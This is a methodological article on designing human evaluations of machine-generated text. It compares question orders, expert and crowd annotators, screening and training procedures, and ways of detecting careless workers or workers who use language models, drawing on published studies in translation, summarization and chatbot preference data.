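A standard procedure in machine translation research uses this order. In Error Span Annotation, which Kocmi and colleagues introduced in 2024, annotators mark each part of a translation that contains an error, label the error minor or major, and then score the translation from 0 to 100. They choose the score themselves instead of calculating it from the marks, so they can decide how much one bad mistranslation matters.

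The procedure falls between two older ones. In direct assessment, annotators only give a score. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics, specialists sort every error into a detailed category, and a formula calculates the score.

| Procedure | What annotators do | Time | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct assessment | Give a score | Shortest | Lowest |
| Error Span Annotation | Mark errors and their severity, then give a score | In between | Similar to full classification |
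| Multidimensional Quality Metrics | Mark and classify every error | Longest | High, but needs specialists |

Kocmi and colleagues compared the procedures on English-to-German translations by 12 systems and a human translator, taken from the 2023 round of WMT, an annual translation competition. WMT's organizers adopted Error Span Annotation for their main human evaluation the following year.

Having annotators mark errors in a translation before they score it is the best practical case for putting the overall score last. They have to read closely enough to find the errors, and they can still see their marks while they decide on a score. But the benefit may come from reading more closely, and testing this would require a study that compares different instructions while keeping the reading equally careful. Errors are also easier to define in a translation, because annotators can check every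 phrase against the source. In an open-ended answer, the main fault may be something missing, which leaves annotators no text to mark.

Agreement with full classification is also not independent proof of quality, because both procedures make annotators look for errors first and could undervalue a translation that has a few small slips but is a pleasure to read.

### Choosing the order

A researcher has to decide whose judgement the study is meant to predict. A long checklist will interfere with predicting the choice of someone who glances at two birthday messages and sends one, but a quick reaction isn't enough to predict the judgement of someone who has thought carefully about two medical answers.

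Annotators may not have a preference until somebody asks for one. Ghafouri and colleagues describe an annotator who rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. They argue that people often form a preference on the spot from whatever seems important at the time. In such cases, removing the aspect questions leaves the annotator to decide what is important, which is closer to what an ordinary reader does, but it doesn't uncover a fixed opinion.

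The times below use the earlier example, in which annotators need two minutes to read a pair and 20 seconds to answer each of four questions.

| Arrangement | Annotator time per pair | Best suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall question last | 3 min 20 s | Considered judgement | The named aspects may get too much weight |
| Overall question first | 3 min 20 s | First reactions, if each person judges only one or two pairs | Annotators may answer the aspect questions to justify their choice |
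| Overall question to a separate group | 5 min 20 s | Spontaneous preference | Nobody's overall answer can be matched with their own aspect answers |
| Order randomised between annotators | 3 min 20 s | Finding out whether the order matters | Only half the answers come from each order |

Putting the overall question first has limited benefit, because after the first pair annotators know that questions about fluency and relevance are coming and will probably start thinking about them while they read. By the twentieth pair, their first reaction is hardly spontaneous. Using a separate group that never sees the aspect questions avoids this problem but requires 60% more annotator time in this example.

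For the same reason, researchers who randomise the order should assign each annotator to one order for the whole study rather than switch orders between pairs. With 500 comparisons in each order, the margin of error for the difference in a system's win rate is about six percentage points, which is enough to detect a large effect but not a subtle one. Asking the same person twice, once in each order, is a poor substitute because people often change their answers even when the question stays the same.

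Researchers can also test whether asking for the overall preference last helps annotators notice false statements. They could take 200 pairs of similar texts, add a false statement to one text in each pair, and compare how often annotators prefer the correct text under each question order. If answering the aspect questions first helps, annotators should prefer the correct text more often when the overall question comes last. Some of the false statements should be in confident prose, since crowd workers are most likely to miss those.

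For medical, legal or technical answers, the overall question should normally come last, after a question about accuracy that annotators have the time and knowledge to answer. For poems, jokes and casual conversation, it is safer to ask a separate group of annotators for the overall preference. When a study covers both kinds of text, or the researcher can't say in advance which judgement matters, randomising the question order takes no extra annotator time and lets the researcher check whether the order affects the result.

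## How expert and crowd judgements differ

Anyone who reads English well can see the grammatical mistakes in output B of the bread example, but judging whether resting the dough relaxes gluten takes some knowledge of baking. We would therefore expect crowd workers to match experts on fluency and do worse on content. The evidence mostly fits this, but researchers have used "expert" for people as different as professional translators and the author of an undergraduate thesis. The experts also usually had other advantages, such as more practice or a chance to correct their answers.

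### Summaries that read well

In *Non-Expert Evaluation of Summarization Systems is Risky*, Gillick and Liu (2010) compared expert and crowd judgements of 100-word summaries, each covering ten news articles. The experts were eight judges employed by the Text Analysis Conference, a competition for summarization systems. Each summary was scored by one judge, from 1 to 10, for linguistic quality and for overall quality. Gillick and Liu then had two Mechanical Turk workers score each summary from eight of the systems. The workers read two reference summaries instead of the ten articles.

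One of the eight "systems" was a simple baseline that copied the opening sentences of the most recent article.

| System | Linguistic quality, experts | Overall quality, experts | Linguistic quality, crowd | Overall quality, crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 6.70 (1st) | 3.64 (6th) | 7.78 (1st) | 7.06 (1st) |
| System A | 5.64 (2nd) | 5.16 (1st) | 7.27 (2nd) | 7.03 (2nd) |
| System H | 5.23 (4th) | 3.20 (8th) | 6.06 (8th) | 5.75 (8th) |

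A journalist wrote the baseline's sentences, and both groups saw that they read well. Only the experts gave the baseline a low overall score. Across all eight systems, average linguistic quality and average overall quality correlate at 0.95 in the crowd's scores but at only 0.14 in the experts'. The crowd workers either cared mostly about readability or found it the easiest thing to judge.

Gillick and Liu conclude that workers judge linguistic quality better than content or overall quality. That conclusion depends heavily on the baseline. Without it, the crowd's average overall scores correlate at 0.98 with the experts', and the two groups rank the other seven systems identically except for one swap between neighbours. The correlation for linguistic quality falls to 0.50. So the workers ranked ordinary summarizers well but had trouble spotting one particular failure, good prose with the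 wrong content. That failure matters more now than in 2010 because current models rarely write badly.

Individual crowd scores were also much noisier. Differences between judges explained 44% of the variation in the crowd's overall scores and 28% in the experts', while differences between systems explained 5% and 13%. But the experts weren't very precise either. The competition happened to include 226 pairs of identical summaries, and an expert who scored both summaries in a pair gave them the same overall score only 53% of the time, though the two scores were within a point of each other 93% of the time.

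### Experts who could see each other's scores

In *SummEval*, Fabbri and colleagues (2020) found an even weaker match between expert and crowd ratings. They used summaries that 16 models had produced from 100 news articles. Five crowd workers and three experts, given the same instructions, rated each summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. Two of the experts had written conference papers on summarization and the third had written a senior thesis on it. The correlation between the two groups' average ratings was close to zero.

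Some examples suggest that the workers were confused about the questions. One summary was factually correct but repeated words and phrases. The experts marked it down for fluency, while the workers marked it down for consistency with the article. The workers also tended to give a summary similar scores on all four questions, which could be a halo effect.

Still, a correlation near zero is surprisingly low. The workers agreed with each other moderately well (0.49, corrected for chance), so they were presumably responding to something in the summaries, and one would expect it to overlap at least a little with what the experts saw. The correlation may be low partly because most summaries were nearly perfect on some questions, which left little variation in the scores to correlate. For example, the experts' average fluency score was above 4.4 for all but two of the models.

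In the first round of ratings, the experts agreed with each other less than the crowd workers did (0.41 against 0.49). The experts' agreement rose to 0.71 only after a second round, in which they rechecked the ratings where they differed most and could see each other's scores. *HaRiM+* (2022) treats this improvement as a reason to trust the experts over the crowd, and *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025) also cites the experts' higher agreement on this dataset. But raters who can see each other's scores will move closer together whether or not their ratings become more accurate. The crowd workers had no second round, so the fair comparison is between the two groups' first-round figures.

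### Teachers and crowd workers reading stories

Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021), in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, used as experts three English teachers who each had a degree or certificate in teaching English as a second language. The teachers rated 200 stories by Reddit users and 200 by GPT-2, an early language model, all at most 150 words long. They answered four questions, each on a scale from 1 to 5, about grammar, coherence, relevance to the prompt and how enjoyable the story was. For each story, three crowd workers answered the same questions. The workers had to be in an English-speaking country and have a good record on the platform.

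GPT-2's stories were grammatical but soon stopped following the prompt, so a competent reader should have rated them lower on everything except grammar. The table shows how many points higher the human stories scored. In the first column, the human stories' score is the average of three runs on different days.

| Question | Crowd, one story at a time | Crowd, both stories side by side | Teachers, one story at a time |
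|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.06 |
| Coherence | 0.21 | 0.44 | 0.65 |
| Relevance | 0.19 | 0.79 | 1.28 |
| Enjoyment | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.73 |

Workers who saw one story at a time barely distinguished human stories from GPT-2's. On one of the three days, the human stories scored slightly lower for grammar, and on another they scored slightly lower for enjoyment. When other workers with no more training than the first group saw a human story and a GPT-2 story together, the gaps in scores grew to about two-thirds the size of the teachers' on every question except grammar, where there was no gap.

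The teachers also had something to compare with, because they rated all the human stories a week before the GPT-2 stories, whereas the workers who rated GPT-2's stories alone had not rated any human ones. The teachers said they needed 10 to 20 stories before their ratings settled, and most of the workers rated only one or two. Some of the teachers' advantage therefore came from the way they did the task, and it's impossible to say how much would have remained if the workers had also read 200 human stories first.

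Many workers can't have read the stories properly. On average, about 42% of the ratings came from people who typically spent less than 40 seconds on a story and its four questions. The times Mechanical Turk recorded were too long to show this, because workers can accept several tasks at once and the clock runs on all of them. One worker with a recorded average of 360 seconds actually averaged 22. The teachers averaged 70 seconds on a human story and 87 on a GPT-2 story, which took longer partly because they kept trying to work out what the author had meant.

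Three ratings of each of 200 stories cost $187.50 from the teachers, not much more than the $144 from crowd workers. Karpinska and colleagues repeated the study with three certified teachers from Upwork, a site for hiring freelancers, at $262.50 per 200 stories. These teachers also rated the human stories higher on everything but grammar.

### What untrained readers notice

Workers who read quickly probably judge what they notice first. Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That’s ‘Human’ Is Not Gold*, gave 780 crowd workers five texts each and asked whether a person or a machine had written each one. The texts were stories, news articles and recipes. Workers who saw texts by GPT-3, a model from 2020, were right 50% of the time, the same as guessing.

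The researchers then sorted 150 of the workers' explanations by what they mentioned. Form, such as spelling, grammar and tone, accounted for 47% of the labels, and content for 25%. The rest concerned what machines can or can't do. One worker wrote, "Usually AI has terrible grammer".

That comment also shows why the result may not apply to questions about quality. People who expect machines to make grammatical mistakes have good reason to look for them when trying to identify machine-written text, but they might pay more attention to content when choosing the more useful of two answers. The study is better evidence about training.

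| Training before the task | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Written advice on what to look for | 52% |
| Three practice texts, with the answers explained | 55% |
| Three practice pairs, one human and one machine text in each | 53% |

The practice texts doubled the share of comments about content, to 50%, but raised accuracy by only five points. People can learn from three examples what to look at without learning to judge it. Three examples are a poor test of training in general, though, because the teachers needed several times as many stories just to settle on a scale.

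### Professional translators

Translation is a good test of whether expertise matters, because a reader who doesn't know both languages well can't fully check the result. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) re-evaluated ten sets of translations, some human and some machine, for each of two language pairs from the 2020 round of WMT, an annual translation competition. Professional translators and crowd workers both scored them from 0 to 6, with the whole document in view.

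| | English to German | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between best and worst, crowd | 0.46 | 0.28 |
| Gap between best and worst, professionals | 1.84 | 0.45 |
| Correlation between the two groups' rankings | 0.94 | 0.33 |

In German, the two groups ranked the translations in almost the same order, but the differences between the professionals' scores were four times as large. In the other direction, the rankings had little in common. The professionals ranked both human translations above every machine translation, while the crowd ranked one second and the other seventh. Crowd scores were noisier because each passage was scored by only one worker but by three professionals, and noise can easily change the order when only 0.28 points separate first from last.

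Noise is a less likely explanation for one of the German results. Linguists had rewritten a human translation as freely as they could without changing its meaning. The professionals ranked this version third, ahead of every machine translation, but the crowd ranked it fifth, behind two machine translations. Freitag and colleagues think that crowd workers prefer literal translations because these are easier to check. Someone who compares a free translation with its source word by word will find many differences, even where a translator can see that the meaning is the same.

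The paper's best-known result is that the official WMT rankings barely match those from professionals who marked every error. This result is weaker evidence about crowd workers. The official raters for German were a mix of researchers and translators. The official raters for Chinese were crowd workers, but they compared each translation with a reference instead of with the source.

Crowd workers also seem to be more lenient. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) describes a project covering 11 languages in which crowd workers consistently gave machine translations higher fluency and adequacy scores than professional translators did. Earlier studies had supported the use of crowd workers, but *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) points out that those studies compared them with developers of translation systems, who are usually not professional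 translators. The systems were also worse then, so their errors were easier for non-experts to spot.

### Graduates and crowd workers on chatbot answers

MultiPref provides newer evidence on model responses, the kind of text that people now compare most often. Two crowd workers and two experts judged each pair of responses. According to *Diverging Preferences*, all the annotators came through Prolific, and MultiPref's creators used their education, such as whether they had a graduate degree, to decide who counted as an expert. The experts were in effect crowd workers with more education. This comparison is cleaner than most because both groups came from the same platform.

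Agreement was low overall. *Diverging Preferences* gives a weighted kappa of 0.268 across all four annotators, near the bottom of the "fair" range. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) separated the expert and crowd annotators.

| Who is being compared | How often they gave the same answer |
|---|---|
| The two experts | 49.9% |
| The two crowd workers, on pairs where the experts agreed | 55% |
| Experts and crowd, on pairs where each group agreed internally | 76.4% |

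The second figure follows from Jha's counts. Jha gives no rate for the crowd workers on all pairs, but it was probably somewhat below 55%, since the pairs the experts disagreed on are likely harder for everyone. This suggests that the experts were about as divided as the crowd.

The third row covers 2,885 pairs. The two groups named opposite winners in 9.2% of them, and in most of the other mismatches one group had called a tie. Jha presents this as the effect of choosing one kind of annotator over another. But two groups with identical tastes would also clash sometimes. Suppose 80% of all possible annotators would prefer response A and 20% would prefer B, whether or not they are experts. Two people picked at random will both choose A 64% of the time and both choose B 4% of the time. If two such groups are each unanimous, they will name opposite winners in

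(2 × 0.64 × 0.04) / (0.68 × 0.68) = 11% of cases.

That is more than the 9.2% observed, even with no difference between the groups. A proper test would need at least four experts per pair, to measure how often two of them contradict the other two.

Jha's second dataset, MT-Bench, comes close to such a test. It is a set of questions for comparing chatbots, and the benchmark's authors and a group of recruited experts judged some of the same pairs. On the 246 items where each group was unanimous, their judgements differed 30.5% of the time, and they chose opposite winners 8.5% of the time. The two groups of experts therefore contradicted each other about as often as experts and crowd workers did in MultiPref, although the texts were different.

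There is one sign of a systematic difference. When Jha had three language models judge the MultiPref pairs, all three agreed more often with the crowd than with the experts, by 4 to 7 percentage points. The cause is still unknown. Jha considered whether the experts' answers were noisier, which would lower any judge's agreement with them, but dropped this explanation because the gap was smallest for the most consistent judges, where noise should have made it largest.

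MultiPref's six models ranked in the same order whether experts or crowdworkers judged them. Their win rates differed by up to 2.8 points between the two groups, and Jha estimates that shifts of this size would change the order of at least two models 86% of the time in a ranking of ten. As with question order, the choice of annotators is a greater risk for a reward model, which learns from the individual answers.

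### Where crowd comparisons work

Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues (2025), in *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation*, reached a more favourable conclusion about the crowd. Their dataset, CrowdRAG-25, contains answers to search queries, each based on passages from a search engine. People wrote half of the answers and GPT-4o wrote the rest. For 1,352 pairs, five Prolific workers said which answer:

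- better answers the query
- is easier to follow
- has a more consistent writing style
- looks at more aspects of the topic
- explains things in more detail
- is clearer about how different views fit together
- is better overall

The researchers found these comparisons reliable and good value. They judged them better than having people or a language model score one answer at a time. They also checked a sample against expert judgements and saw no sign that most workers had failed at the task.

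Gienapp and colleagues did several things to make the crowd's job easier. Workers always had two answers to compare, which also helped the crowd in the story experiment. Five workers judged every pair, and the judgements of those who seemed more competent counted for more. All of them had English as their main language and an approval rate above 99%. Most importantly, workers could answer every question by reading the two texts. They were not asked about factual correctness or consistency with the sources, because judging those would have required comparing the answers with the passages in detail.

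Even so, the workers were quick, taking 25 minutes on average for a set of 15 pairs, or 100 seconds a pair. The two answers in a pair totalled roughly 540 words, so reading both in full would have meant more than 300 words a minute, with no time left for seven questions. Skimming may show which answer has more detail, but it is a poor way to check whether the detail is right.

Using five workers helps most when their mistakes are independent. If each then has a 65% chance of picking the better text, the majority will be right 76% of the time. But extra workers don't help when they all tend to make the same mistakes. In Gillick and Liu's study, for example, ten times as many workers would probably still have ranked the baseline first.

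### What the experts had besides expertise

In nearly every comparison, the experts differed from the crowd in more than skill.

| Study | Experts | Other differences |
|---|---|---|
| Gillick and Liu | Judges employed by a summarization competition | Crowd workers averaged only about five tasks each and never saw the articles |
| Fabbri and colleagues | Three people who had written about summarization | Experts had a second round and could see each other's scores |
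| Karpinska and colleagues | Three English teachers | Each teacher rated 400 stories, starting with the human ones |
| Freitag and colleagues | Six professional translators on each rating task | Each professional scored thousands of passages, and three scored each one |
| MultiPref | Annotators who qualified through their education | Few known differences, since everyone came from the same platform |

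The gap between experts and crowd looks smallest in the last row, where the other differences between them are also smallest. This is consistent with practice and supervision accounting for much of the experts' advantage, but it isn't proof, because MultiPref also has the loosest definition of an expert. A graduate degree in biology doesn't provide practice at judging chatbot answers in the way that working as a translator provides practice at checking translations.

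*PO-EMO* (2020), a study of the emotions that poems evoke, has the same problem. The experts agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.70, while groups of ten crowd workers agreed with the experts at only 0.24. The researchers acknowledge that they trained the experts differently and could supervise them throughout, which was not possible with the crowd.

Higher pay alone doesn't seem to close the gap. When Gillick and Liu raised the payment from 7 to 10 cents per summary, they had to reject more of the work. They suspect that the higher rate attracted people who mainly wanted to earn money quickly. But both rates were so low that a worker who spent 90 seconds on each summary would have earned $2.80 an hour at the first and $4 at the second, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of decent pay. Paying per task also rewards speed, however high the rate, whereas WebGPT's contractors earned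 an hourly wage.

To isolate the effect of expertise, a study could give crowd workers and experts the same hourly wage, the same 20 practice items and the same number of pairs, and require both groups to spend long enough to read the texts. If the crowd's judgements match the experts', the researcher can spend less on recruitment and more on practice. Any remaining gap is much more likely to reflect what the experts know.

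### Missing a fault or not minding it

When a gap between expert and crowd judgements remains after such a test, the crowd may have missed a fault that the experts saw, or may have seen it and not cared. The experts are better judges only if the crowd missed the fault.

In some of the results, crowd workers clearly missed faults. Whether a statement is false does not depend on who reads it, and in Hosking and colleagues' experiment the researchers found several times as many false statements as the crowd did. Crowd workers who counted repetition as a factual error were also mistaken, given how the instructions defined repetition and factual accuracy.

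Most disagreements over chatbot answers seem to be about taste, and a graduate degree doesn't make an annotator right about matters such as whether an answer should have bullet points. *Diverging Preferences* examined a sample of MultiPref pairs that had split the annotators, and attributed 38% of the disagreements partly to length, 20% to formatting and 20% to an ambiguous prompt. Errors in the responses played a part in only 14%.

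Trained writers and ordinary readers can also differ in taste. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, the 28 trained writers mostly preferred human excerpts to those from language models that had only received a prompt, while lay readers preferred the models' excerpts. After the models were trained on an author's complete works, the writers mostly preferred the models' excerpts too. The writers may notice clichés that other readers miss, perhaps because they have read more of them. But a reader who enjoys a familiar phrase hasn't made an error, and that preference matters to a publisher who wants to sell books to that reader.

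A crowd worker who disagrees with an expert may have missed a fault or may consider it less important. A researcher can test which by showing the worker the expert's reason. Suppose the worker prefers output A, which the expert rejected because it gives the wrong date. If the worker switches after reading the reason, they had probably missed the mistake. If they agree that the date is wrong but still prefer A, they and the expert have different priorities. Annotators should see only the reason and not be told that it came from an expert, because some people will defer to an expert whatever the argument.

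Experts also miss things and have their own tastes. Karpinska and colleagues similarly had two of their teachers discuss 60 stories on which they had disagreed strongly. The teachers first rated the stories again, and in about 20% of cases one of them changed their earlier rating. Some other disagreements came from a gap in general knowledge, or from slang that suited the story but broke the rules of grammar. The teachers reached a consensus on 80% of the stories, and the remaining disagreements came down to how strict each teacher was.

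The professional translators also varied in strictness. Among the six who marked errors in the Chinese-to-English translations, the strictest gave an average penalty of 6.27 points and the most lenient 3.50, although all had similar training and workloads. Researchers who use only one expert can therefore mistake that person's standards for differences in the quality of the texts. It is safer to have two or three experts each judge every system, because each expert's strictness then affects all the systems alike.

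### When the intended readers are the right judges

The intended readers are the best judges of whether they like a text, find it easy to follow or would use it. If an app writes birthday messages, its users' preferences are the result that matters, and poets' judgements could only help to explain them. But readers are poor judges of anything they can't observe. A patient can say which of two explanations of a drug is clearer, but not which one gives the right dose. Similarly, a German reader who doesn't know Chinese can judge how natural a translation from Chinese sounds without being able to tell whether it matches the source.

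Crowd workers are not necessarily a text's intended readers. A native English speaker on Prolific may find a text easy that is too hard for someone learning the language, and a person judging legal advice for a few cents has less at stake than someone facing eviction. Different groups of readers can also prefer different systems. A researcher who wants to know what teenagers or nurses prefer should recruit them, even if they have no experience of judging texts.

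When it matters both that readers like a text and that it is correct, it makes sense to split the questions between two groups. The intended readers can compare the texts on fluency, relevance and overall preference, while specialists check accuracy. Adding more crowd workers can't replace the specialists if none of them can tell whether, for example, a dose is right. At the rate Gienapp and colleagues paid, one worker's answers to seven questions about a pair cost 37 cents before fees. Ten minutes of an expert's time would cost about $3.33 at the $20 an hour that Karpinska and colleagues' teachers earned, and a doctor or lawyer would charge far more. One expert check therefore costs at least as much as nine crowd workers, so most studies can afford it only for a sample of the pairs.

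## Recruiting, training and checking the annotators

Some crowd workers can read more carefully than some teachers, so researchers need evidence about each annotator before paying for thousands of answers. A sensible order is to pilot the questions, screen the applicants, train those who pass, and keep checking their work during the main task.

### The pilot

A pilot tests the questions more than the people. Thomson and Reiter (2020), in *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*, wanted annotators to mark every factual error in machine-written basketball reports. Their pilots exposed several problems:

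- Some annotators struggled with linguistic categories such as "incorrect referring expression", so the final version used plain ones such as "incorrect number".
- Some put too many errors under "other", so the new instructions made it a last resort.
- Some took "frontcourt" to mean three players and others two, so they disagreed about whether a sentence was true. A glossary didn't always help, since people who think they know a word may not look it up.

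If annotators split into two groups that each answer consistently, they are probably reading the question in two ways, as in the "frontcourt" problem, and a better definition should help. If the disagreement is scattered, they are more likely to be guessing or comparing texts that hardly differ. If most answers to a question are ties, the prompts may not bring out the quality it asks about.

A pilot also helps to set the budget, though its timings can mislead. *LONGEVAL* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) is a study of how to check long summaries against their sources. The researchers estimated the time by doing the task themselves, but some of the freelancers they hired needed up to an hour longer, and they paid them for the actual time. A pilot can also overestimate the time, because the first few items can be unusually slow. When annotators worked through a summary clause by clause,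 the first five clauses took a median of 116 seconds each, compared with 41 seconds for all clauses, presumably because the annotators were still getting to know the source.

### The screening test

Krishna and colleagues screened applicants for *LONGEVAL* by highlighting a clause in a summary and asking whether the source supported it. They had altered half of the clauses, for example by adding a negation or swapping a name. Nine freelancers from the hiring site Upwork took the test, and the six who scored at least 85% were hired.

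The researchers had also tried Mechanical Turk, admitting only workers with the platform's "Master" status and an approval rating above 90%.

| | Correct answers | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk workers | 62% | 0.15 |
| Freelancers with professional writing experience | 90% | 0.71 |

Guessing would give about 50%, so people who did little better than chance had met the platform's own quality standards. It isn't clear whether the 90% includes the three freelancers who failed. If it doesn't, the gap in the table is too large, because only the freelancer group excludes its weakest members. The sources were also stories of about 5,000 words, and a fluency test on short texts would probably show a smaller difference between the groups.

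In *RANKGEN*, Krishna, Chang and colleagues (2022) screened applicants for a comparison task with a paid test. Applicants read a passage from a book or Wikipedia article and chose between its real continuation and a distractor from elsewhere in the same document. The test had 20 pairs and a pass mark of 80%, below the 90–95% that the researchers expected from people. Applicants earned $10 for the test, and about half passed. In the main task, annotators earned $1 for each pair they judged and briefly explained in writing, plus a $10 bonus for every 100 pairs.

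Twenty pairs are enough to keep out guessers, but not everyone who is mediocre:

| Applicant's true accuracy | Chance of getting at least 16 of 20 right |
|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 0.6% |
| 70% | 24% |
| 90% | 96% |

This test measures whether someone can judge relevance. Humans wrote both passages, so passing it is little evidence that someone can judge fluency. A study that asks about fluency, relevance and similarity needs some test pairs for each. A fluency pair, for example, could be two copies of a text, one with added grammatical mistakes. Overall preference can't be tested this way because there is usually no right answer.

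A test that nearly everyone passes is probably too easy to be useful. If nearly everyone fails the same item, the researcher should check the answer key before blaming the applicants.

### Twelve workers out of 200

Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2023) used a longer selection process on Mechanical Turk in *A Needle in a Haystack*. To apply, workers needed more than 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 99%. They studied examples, restated the instructions in their own words and answered six yes-or-no questions about each of three summaries. The researchers compared these answers with their own. As an attention check, the last summary included an instruction to ignore the task and select particular answers. Workers who did well went on to ten longer tasks, which took about an hour altogether.

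| Stage | Workers remaining |
|---|---|
| Took the first test | 200 |
| Passed the attention check | 138 |
| Made no more than one mistake | 26 |
| Finished all ten longer tasks | 12 (6%) |

The researchers then asked workers to rate how much of one summary's information appeared in another, which is close to asking how similar the two are in meaning. The eight selected workers who finished this task had an alpha (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.534, compared with 0.080 among 276 workers who had not gone through the selection.

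Filtering the answers of unscreened workers afterwards worked less well, so it seems better to screen workers first. Keeping only workers who had spent long enough reading and finished at least three tasks hardly changed agreement. A statistical filter that estimates each worker's competence raised agreement to 0.380, but left an average of only 2.4 workers per task.

High agreement did not guarantee correct answers. On 50 questions, the selected workers' scores correlated at only 0.03 with expert judgements. The 95% interval ran from −0.61 to 0.65, so the result is almost uninformative, but Zhang and colleagues rightly suggest adding a separate check of correctness.

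The cost of $43 per selected worker looks low partly because the first test paid $1 for about half an hour. At $15 an hour, that test would have cost $1,500 for 200 people instead of $200. The poor pay may also explain some of the failed attention checks.

Better pay doesn't remove the need to screen annotators. Thomson and Reiter paid about $20 an hour and asked applicants to find at least 70% of the known errors in a text. Of the 18 who took the test, ten made no effort, four tried and failed, and one passed but took no further work. The remaining three were all men who regularly played or watched basketball. Their background suited them to checking basketball facts, but in a study of overall preference, a screening test can also narrow the range of tastes.

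### Training with discussed examples

Training gives annotators a shared idea of what each question means. The best measurement of its effect here comes from *Rethinking Human Evaluation Protocol for Text-to-Video Models* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2024), in which people compared pairs of machine-generated videos. One group of annotators recruited by the laboratory received only definitions, while another first studied detailed guidance with examples and an analysis of each. The researchers measured how well each group agreed with Mechanical Turk workers, whom they treated as professionals.

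| Question | Untrained annotators and Turk workers | Trained annotators and Turk workers | Turk workers with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video quality | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Match with the prompt | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Overall preference | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.30 |

Training raised agreement among the laboratory's annotators on every question. For example, alpha rose from 0.15 to 0.24 on the match with the prompt. After training, the laboratory's annotators agreed with each other almost as much as the Turk workers did.

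These "professionals" were Turk workers with Master status who earned five cents per task and had received the same training. The higher agreement therefore shows that people were applying the same definitions, which is what a researcher wants from an aspect question, but it doesn't show that their answers were more accurate. The study was about video, so the effect may be larger or smaller for text.

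The rise in agreement on overall preference is harder to interpret. Under the guidance, annotators had to consider the other five qualities along with their own taste, so they may have learned from it a way to combine their earlier answers. Training people only on the aspect questions is safer for a study of what ordinary readers like.

In a text study, annotators could judge 20 examples alone, discuss the ones they disagreed on, and judge 20 new examples alone. If agreement rises only on the examples they discussed, they have learned those answers and not the definition. If agreement also rises on the new examples, but they do no better on items with known answers, they may have learned to make the same mistake.

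### Checks during the main task

People who pass a test can still get tired or careless. Typical signs are shorter and shorter times per pair, a growing share of ties, and the same answer to every aspect question. Several checks can be built into the task itself:

| Check | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Distractor items, such as an answer to a different prompt | Guessing and not reading | Poor judgement of subtle differences |
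| Repeated items, with the two texts swapped | Unstable answers and a habit of choosing one side | Consistent mistakes |
| Shuffled positions throughout | A preference for the left or right text | Careless answers spread over both sides |
| A minimum reading time | Answers too quick to involve reading | People who leave the page open |
| A maximum time | Abandoned tasks and long interruptions | Anyone who rushes |

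A single distractor is a weak test because half of guessers will pass it. With ten distractors, only about 1% of guessers would get nine or more right. Careful people also slip occasionally, so one failure shouldn't disqualify anybody. *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks* (2026) makes the same point about attention checks in surveys, where attentive people sometimes misread an instruction and inattentive people sometimes pass by luck. In one experiment that used four checks, their results were only modestly correlated with each other.

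The standard for consistency on repeated items should also be realistic. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* chose the same response again only 68% of the time, so an annotator who makes the same choice twice on 70% of close pairs may be conscientious.

Shuffling which system's text appears on the left prevents annotators who habitually choose that side from favouring one system. It also makes the habit easier to detect. An annotator who judges 100 shuffled pairs without declaring a tie should usually choose the left text between 40 and 60 times, so choosing it 75 times is a warning sign.

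Completion times are useful when combined with other evidence. One of the selected workers in Zhang and colleagues' study agreed unusually poorly with everyone else, and had usually submitted scores before someone reading 130 words a minute could have finished the article. Removing this worker raised the group's alpha from 0.396 to 0.454. But 130 words a minute is slow for silent reading, so a rule based on that speed alone would reject many honest people. A tight time limit is also risky because it may push careful readers to skim.

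Researchers should write down the rules for excluding annotators before they see which system is winning. Otherwise they could keep removing people until they get the result they hoped for. They also shouldn't exclude anyone merely for having an unusual overall preference.

### Workers who use a language model

An annotator can also paste both texts into a chatbot and submit its answer. The study would then report the chatbot's preferences as human ones. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers who collect written answers from crowd workers or work in related fields, and 44% had noticed language-model use in their data. Most of these had expected it, but half weren't sure what precautions to take.

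Suspected use of language models varies widely between platforms. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same survey about drones on Prolific and Mechanical Turk in 2025. They flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk as likely users of a language model. They relied on records of copying and pasting and on whether participants admitted it, and could not confirm who had used one.

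Programs that complete the whole task on their own seem to be less common, though estimates vary. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* tested 5,200 respondents and detected agents in 11–16% of the Mechanical Turk samples and at most 1% elsewhere. The lead author works for Prolific, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, so the company has an interest in the result. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* found that between 6% and 41% of participants failed its tests for AI, depending on the platform, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. Some of those who failed may have been inattentive people, so the higher figures don't necessarily contradict the lower ones. Both studies suggest that the risk depends heavily on the platform.

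Some familiar checks no longer help much. Researchers in the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues often checked for unusually fast answers, but the participants Xu and Malkin suspected took a median of ten minutes, compared with six for everyone else. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk also backfired, since 29% of participants then gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question.

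Other checks still have some value:

- A request not to use AI. Xu and Malkin flagged none of the 50 Prolific participants who received one, against four of 50 who didn't. That difference could be chance, but *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use* also found that asking reduces use without ending it.
- A comprehension question. Only 67% of suspected users answered it correctly, compared with 91% of the others, perhaps because they used a model for the written answers and clicked through the rest.
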